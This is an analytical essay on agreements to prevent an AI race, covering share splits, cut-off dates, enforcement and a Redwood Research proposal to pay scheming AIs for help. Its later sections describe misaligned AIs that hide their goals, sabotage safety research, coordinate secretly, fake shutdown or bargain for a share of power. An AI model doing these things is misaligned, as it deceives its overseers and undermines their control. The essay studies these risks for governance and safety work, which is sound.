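The two sides have to be able to bargain before the race starts. AI companies already know about their rivals and are buying chips, but they have no AI systems that could negotiate a merger or be trusted with the result. By the time such systems exist, much of the buildup will be over.

Each side also has to learn what the other has, including any secret weapon. One AI could promise its rival a larger share if an inspection confirmed that the rival had such a weapon. The rival would then have a reason to reveal it, but only if the promise was binding before the inspection began, and the parties have no way to make binding promises. A neutral inspector that neither side could cheat might need control over both sides' resources, which would amount to merging before the bargaining started.

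Even after an inspection, the sides may disagree about who would win. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a side that thinks it has a 0.65 probability of winning expects 52 per cent of the prize on average from fighting. If both sides think this, together they demand at least 104 per cent, so no deal is possible. One suggestion is for the AIs to fight a simulated war, or a real one over 1 per cent of the resources, and divide everything else according to the result. But this works only if the loser accepts the result instead of fighting over the other 99 per cent.

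Finally, the agreement must keep either side from taking its resources back. The parties could build the successor at a site they both monitor and hand over their resources in small steps, so that neither gains much by stopping halfway. Both original systems would still have to shut down at the end, and one that only pretended to could attack a weaker world.

A superintelligence might be able to solve these problems, but it could also be better at deception, and nobody knows which ability would grow faster. The possibility of an immediate merger is therefore a poor reason to expect no race. Companies and states could still agree on shares before a merger is technically possible.

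### Why uncertainty helps

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, presents a case for agreeing on shares early in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). The paper's main example is hypothetical and concerns the period before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would speed up AI research and quickly become far more capable.

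In a simple example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Each thinks it has a 50% chance of winning. Each power's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

The winner's utility is then 4 and the loser's is 0, so the gamble has an expected utility of 2. A guaranteed 100 units would also give a utility of 2. An even split would give each power 5,000 units, fifty times as much, but each would accept any guaranteed share above 1 per cent rather than gamble.

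As one power pulls ahead, it demands more and the deal saves less.

| Leader's chance of winning (per cent) | Smallest share the leader will accept (per cent) | Resources left after giving both sides their minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 9,800 |
| 90 | 39.8 | 6,016 |
| 95 | 63.1 | 3,688 |
| 99 | 91.2 | 879 |

Both powers would accept an even split as long as each had a chance of winning between about 8 and 92 per cent. A deal would be possible even if they disagreed about the odds. For example, if each believed it had a 90 per cent chance of winning, together they would demand only 79.6 per cent of the total.

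Forethought also shows that waiting reduces the expected gain from a deal, whatever the present odds. If both sides form their beliefs sensibly, today's estimate of a power's chances already includes everything they expect to learn, so on average news will not change it. But bad news for the weaker power lowers the gain from a deal by more than equally good news raises it. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance today, and in a year that chance is equally likely to be 65 or 95 per cent. The gain from a deal is 8,409 today and 6,633 on average next year.

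The leader might still want to wait. If the two always divided the gain equally, a deal today would give the leader 5,789 units and the weaker power 4,211. A deal next year would give the leader either 5,186 or 8,154, which it values as much as a certain 6,503. The weaker power values its prospects next year at only 2,981. The weaker power can therefore offer the leader 6,700 today and keep 3,300, which leaves both better off than waiting.

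### A party that doesn't mind the gamble

These results depend on utility being logarithmic. A party whose utility is the number of units it gets values the gamble at 5,000.5 units, slightly more than half of the total. It doesn't mind risk, so it gains nothing by accepting the early deal in place of a chance to win everything.

Such a party would still want to save the resources that racing and fighting use up. In the basic contest, two equal sides expect to keep 25 each after a race and a merger, so either would accept a fixed share above 25. If one side already had a large lead that took little to maintain, an agreement would save little, and that side would accept only a split close to the one it expected to win.

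A cautious party does badly when it bargains with one that doesn't mind risk. Suppose humans have logarithmic utility, a misaligned AI values every unit equally, and each has an even chance of winning Forethought's 10,000 units. Humans would accept anything above 100, while the AI would want at least 5,000.5. Nash's bargaining rule gives the AI 86 per cent and humans 14. Humans would much prefer this to the gamble, but the AI would get most of the prize because it minds risk less. An early agreement with a misaligned AI may therefore be attractive but very unequal.

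A merger agreement could use this difference in humans' favour by guaranteeing them a minimum amount, such as enough land and energy to live well, in return for a smaller share of anything beyond that. Forethought illustrates this kind of trade with two people, Annie and Bob, who will each have either 100 or 10 units, depending on how much there turns out to be. Annie doesn't mind risk, but Bob does. Bob promises Annie 30 units if the total is large, and she promises him 8 if it is small. Annie's expected holding rises from 55 to 66, and Bob's uncertain holding becomes worth as much to him as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from 31.6.

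### What the agreement would have to settle

The parties would first need to decide who can sign. A company may be unable to bind the AI it has built, as a government may be unable to bind its successor. Leaders may also gain power or prestige from a conflict while everyone else bears the damage, so they may not want terms that would be good for their country.

The parties also have to choose which assets the agreement covers. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of Britain, the United States and Japan in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. The navies then competed in heavy cruisers, whose numbers it didn't limit. An agreement that covered only chips would similarly push AI developers to compete for better algorithms, electricity supplies or influence over governments.

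A cut-off date, after which new gains no longer count towards a party's share, can cause the rush it is meant to prevent if the parties announce it in advance. Boat owners have rushed in this way before fishing quotas. The date should therefore lie in the past. Developers that expect a past date but don't know which one still have a weak reason to hurry. In the basic contest, a developer that sees a 20 per cent chance that today's purchases will count would spend 5 instead of 25.

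International courts use a similar device, called the critical date, in disputes over territory. When the International Court of Justice decided in 2002 whether Indonesia or Malaysia owned the islands of Ligitan and Sipadan, it looked mainly at what each state had done before 1969, when the dispute emerged. It would consider later acts only if they were a normal continuation of earlier ones and weren't meant to strengthen the state's claim. AI developers would need a rule like this for data centres that were half built on the cut-off date. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 goes further, since nothing a state does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can support a claim to territory there.

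A cut-off date doesn't stop a party from growing stronger afterwards and demanding a new deal. Suppose two sides agree to share a prize of 100 equally, and war would destroy a fifth of it. If each side has 5 units of power, a cheater does best by building 10 more, which gives it 75 per cent of the power. It could then expect 60 from a war, which is 75 per cent of the remaining 80. After subtracting the 10 it spent, it has 50, the same as it would get by keeping the agreement. If each side starts with more than 5 units, cheating leaves the cheater worse off. So a fixed split is easier to keep between parties that are already strong than between newcomers, unless a breakthrough can change the balance with little spending.

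Limits on growth would make that less likely. If both sides grow at the same rate, their relative power stays the same, but small errors in measuring growth add up. If two sides start with equal power and one grows by 60 per cent a year while the other grows by 50, the first will have 58 per cent of their combined power after five years. The parties would therefore have to compare totals as well as yearly growth, and correct any gap before it became large.

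A party that gives up a lead will want compensation, either a larger fixed share or something it can use now, such as chips or access to the other side's models. Immediate compensation doesn't require anyone to trust a promise about the distant future, but chips strengthen the side that receives them.

The parties could also set an expiry date for the agreement. Forethought suggests that a first deal could cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with later talks about the rest. The Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know what the continent's resources were worth. But parties may race for a strong position in the next negotiation, and the existing deal may collapse before then. If 30 per cent of the prize is left for a later split by power, equal sides will each spend 7.5 per cent of the prize's value to win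 a larger part of that 30 per cent. They could reduce this spending by agreeing to keep the old shares if the new talks fail.

Newcomers also need a share, or they have a strong reason to stay outside and build on their own. When countries set up the satellite organisation Intelsat in 1964, the United States held 61 per cent. The founders agreed to reduce their shares proportionally to give later members up to 17 per cent in total, so the American share could fall no lower than 50.6 per cent. AI developers could set aside a reserve in the same way, though a large one might encourage people to start new projects just to claim part of it.

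### Making it hold

Once a party is confident of winning, it has a reason to break the agreement. With an even split of Forethought's 10,000 units, a party with logarithmic utility would break it only if its chance of winning everything were above 92 per cent. A party that values every unit equally would break it above 50 per cent, or above 62.5 per cent if the war destroyed a fifth of the units. Ordinary penalties such as sanctions or a loss of reputation do little to deter a party that expects to control everything afterwards.

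The parties could make the agreement hold by splitting it into a long series of small exchanges. Forethought proposes that they grow in proportion to each other and respond if one grows too fast. This works only if each can observe the other's capabilities, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future.

Suppose the prize is 10 units a year and each party values next year's units at 90 per cent of this year's, which makes the whole stream worth 100 today. An equal split is worth 50 to each side. A side that cheats takes all 10 units in the first year, then faces a race that leaves it 2.5 a year, for a total of 32.5. Cheating is therefore worse than keeping the agreement unless it has more than a 26 per cent chance of ending the contest for good and giving the cheater the entire stream.

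Patience also matters, because a party that valued a unit next year at less than two-thirds of a unit this year would cheat even if it could never win outright. An AI that expects its developers to replace it within months may be in this position.

The parties can reduce the chance of a decisive breach by staying vulnerable to each other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither side could expect to attack and escape retaliation. AI powers might likewise each leave the others some way to disable its data centres. Forethought doubts that this would be stable, since a party might develop a decisive technology in secret. Satellites and inspectors could count missile silos under the American-Soviet arms treaties, but an improved algorithm would be much harder to detect.

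AI might also make promises easier to keep. Each party could hand some decisions to an AI system that would punish a breach even when retaliation no longer helped its owner. The Soviet Union built a crude version called Dead Hand, meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation after an attack had killed the country's leaders. An AI system could respond to a small breach with a small penalty. It could also enforce the deal against its owner, for instance by disabling the owner's chips. But the rival would have to check that the system worked this way, which is as hard as checking the owner's capabilities.

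The parties could instead jointly design an AI enforcer that controls a force strong enough to deter either of them, much as Consensus-1 does in the AI Futures Project's scenario. People have never created a world police force, partly because whoever captured it would rule everyone else. Forethought hopes that an AI enforcer would be harder to capture, since both parties could inspect its motives while designing it. As with Dai's one-time check, nobody yet has a reliable way to do this.

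An AI arbiter with no army has an easier task. The parties would agree on a model, the exact wording of the question it has to answer and when it will answer. They could test it for fairness first and allow it to cancel the deal if the question turned out to have no clear answer. It could rule, for example, on whether a new data centre breaks a growth limit. But a party that trained the model or chose its test questions might have influenced the result, so the parties would also have to bargain over the choice of arbiter.

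Gradually merging some functions might be the most familiar method. European states combined their trade policies and competition rules, and many also combined their currencies, partly to make war between them unthinkable. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib proposed in 2025 that rival powers develop frontier AI jointly. A reader who replied to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a post announcing Forethought's paper, suggested that the United States and China build a single superintelligence aligned to "the good". That would remove the race between them, but they would have to agree on what the good is, and one mistake in the shared system would put everyone at risk.

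### Deciding too soon

The main objection to fixing shares early is that people would make enormous decisions before they understood them. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers that represented a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and didn't know what the vouchers might become worth, so they quickly sold them for very little. A small group of insiders became extremely rich. A country might likewise give up most of space because its leaders had no use for it yet.

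Drafters would also struggle to write rules for things nobody has imagined. If a resource the agreement doesn't mention becomes valuable because of a new technology, the parties again have a reason to grab it before they merge.

Forethought proposes several safeguards for private deals about future wealth. Only people who understood what they were signing could take part, and a court or a later AI could cancel deals that were plainly unwise when made. Society could also cap the share of their future resources that people may commit at, say, 10 per cent. In a merger, a lower cap would leave the parties freer to change their minds but would also leave them more to race for. With a 10 per cent cap, the other 90 per cent would be open to a split by power, and two equal sides would each still spend 22.5 on grabbing.

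An agreement can lock in who owns the resources and leave the parties free to decide later how to use them. Two powers that each own half of space can still reflect, trade or merge, whereas a single winner might impose one set of values on everyone. Forethought sees this as a strong argument for power-sharing, particularly for people who are unsure which values are right.

The deal could still be unfair to everyone outside it. Forethought's general case for such deals assumes that they help the parties and harm nobody else. If two states divide resources that nobody owns, the other states lose whatever share they might have claimed, so they may refuse to recognise the agreement or start competing projects.

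### Deals with misaligned AIs

Most of the agreements above are between states or companies, but developers could also try to make a deal with an AI they have built. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that act strategically and hide their misaligned goals, but are too weak to have more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. More capable models will soon replace such an AI and probably won't share its goals, so it has little to lose by bargaining. Its help could make those later models much less dangerous.

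In the proposed deal, the developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would show how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, report any security flaws it knows about, and disclose the signals its copies could use to cooperate secretly. The proposal needs the foundation because AIs have no legal standing to sign contracts. The trustees would probably invest most of the money until people could check whether the AI had kept its word.

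Suppose the AI has a 1 per cent chance of taking a prize of 100 and doesn't mind risk. If it were sure of being paid, it would prefer any offer above 1 to attempting a takeover. If it thought the chance of payment was only 25 per cent, it would want more than 4. Suppose also that its help would reduce the chance that a later AI takes everything from 20 to 15 per cent. Humans would gain about 5 from that help, so a deal would be just possible. If the AI put the chance of payment at 10 per cent, it would want more than 10, and the deal would fail even though both sides could gain from it.

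This is why Redwood Research treats credibility as the main obstacle. Developers could offer more to make up for the AI's doubts, but a very high offer might look like a trick. They could pay at once whenever they can check the AI's help immediately, and set up the foundation before they need it. Companies also routinely tell their models false things while testing them, which gives an AI good reason to doubt an offer. Redwood Research suggests that companies promise never to lie in messages carrying a marker only they can produce.

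The AI also has trouble making credible promises, because it might hide its best ideas or continue its sabotage in secret. Future investigators with better tools could examine stored records of its behaviour and decide how much to pay it, which also gives the AI a reason to want humans to stay in control. An AI that cares only about the near future would not wait for that payment. Models also usually remember nothing between conversations, so developers would have to teach the AI about the deal through training, perhaps on documents it had helped to write.

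This deal pays the AI for helping, unlike a merger that splits the prize by power, but the payment still depends partly on the AI's chance of taking over. If developers were known to pay according to the threat, later models would have a reason to become more threatening before coming forward. Paying for verified help and improving security would both reduce this incentive.

Others have proposed giving AIs broader rights instead of making individual deals with them. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI rights would make humans safer, and Barnett and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defend related ideas, such as giving AIs a stake in the future. If AIs could own property, they would have something to lose in a war. Property might also give them a lawful way to build up power before a merger.

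### Signs that an agreement is failing

People who monitor an early share agreement could watch for these signs:

- A party asks to move the cut-off date or wants exceptions for projects it started afterwards.
- A party's spending grows fastest on assets that the agreement doesn't count.
- Its reported compute stays just below the limit while its electricity use keeps rising.
- The other parties notice small breaches and do nothing, or respond to a minor breach as if it were an attack.
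- A party that is falling behind stops receiving the compensation it was promised.
- A party replaces or retrains the arbiter, or rejects a ruling it had agreed to accept.
- Outsiders are growing faster than the members, and nobody has offered them a share.
- The expiry date is close, talks on renewal haven't started, and spending is rising.
- Officials in one country begin to describe victory as nearly certain.
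- A developer breaks a promise to one of its AI systems, or takes control of the foundation that holds the AI's money.
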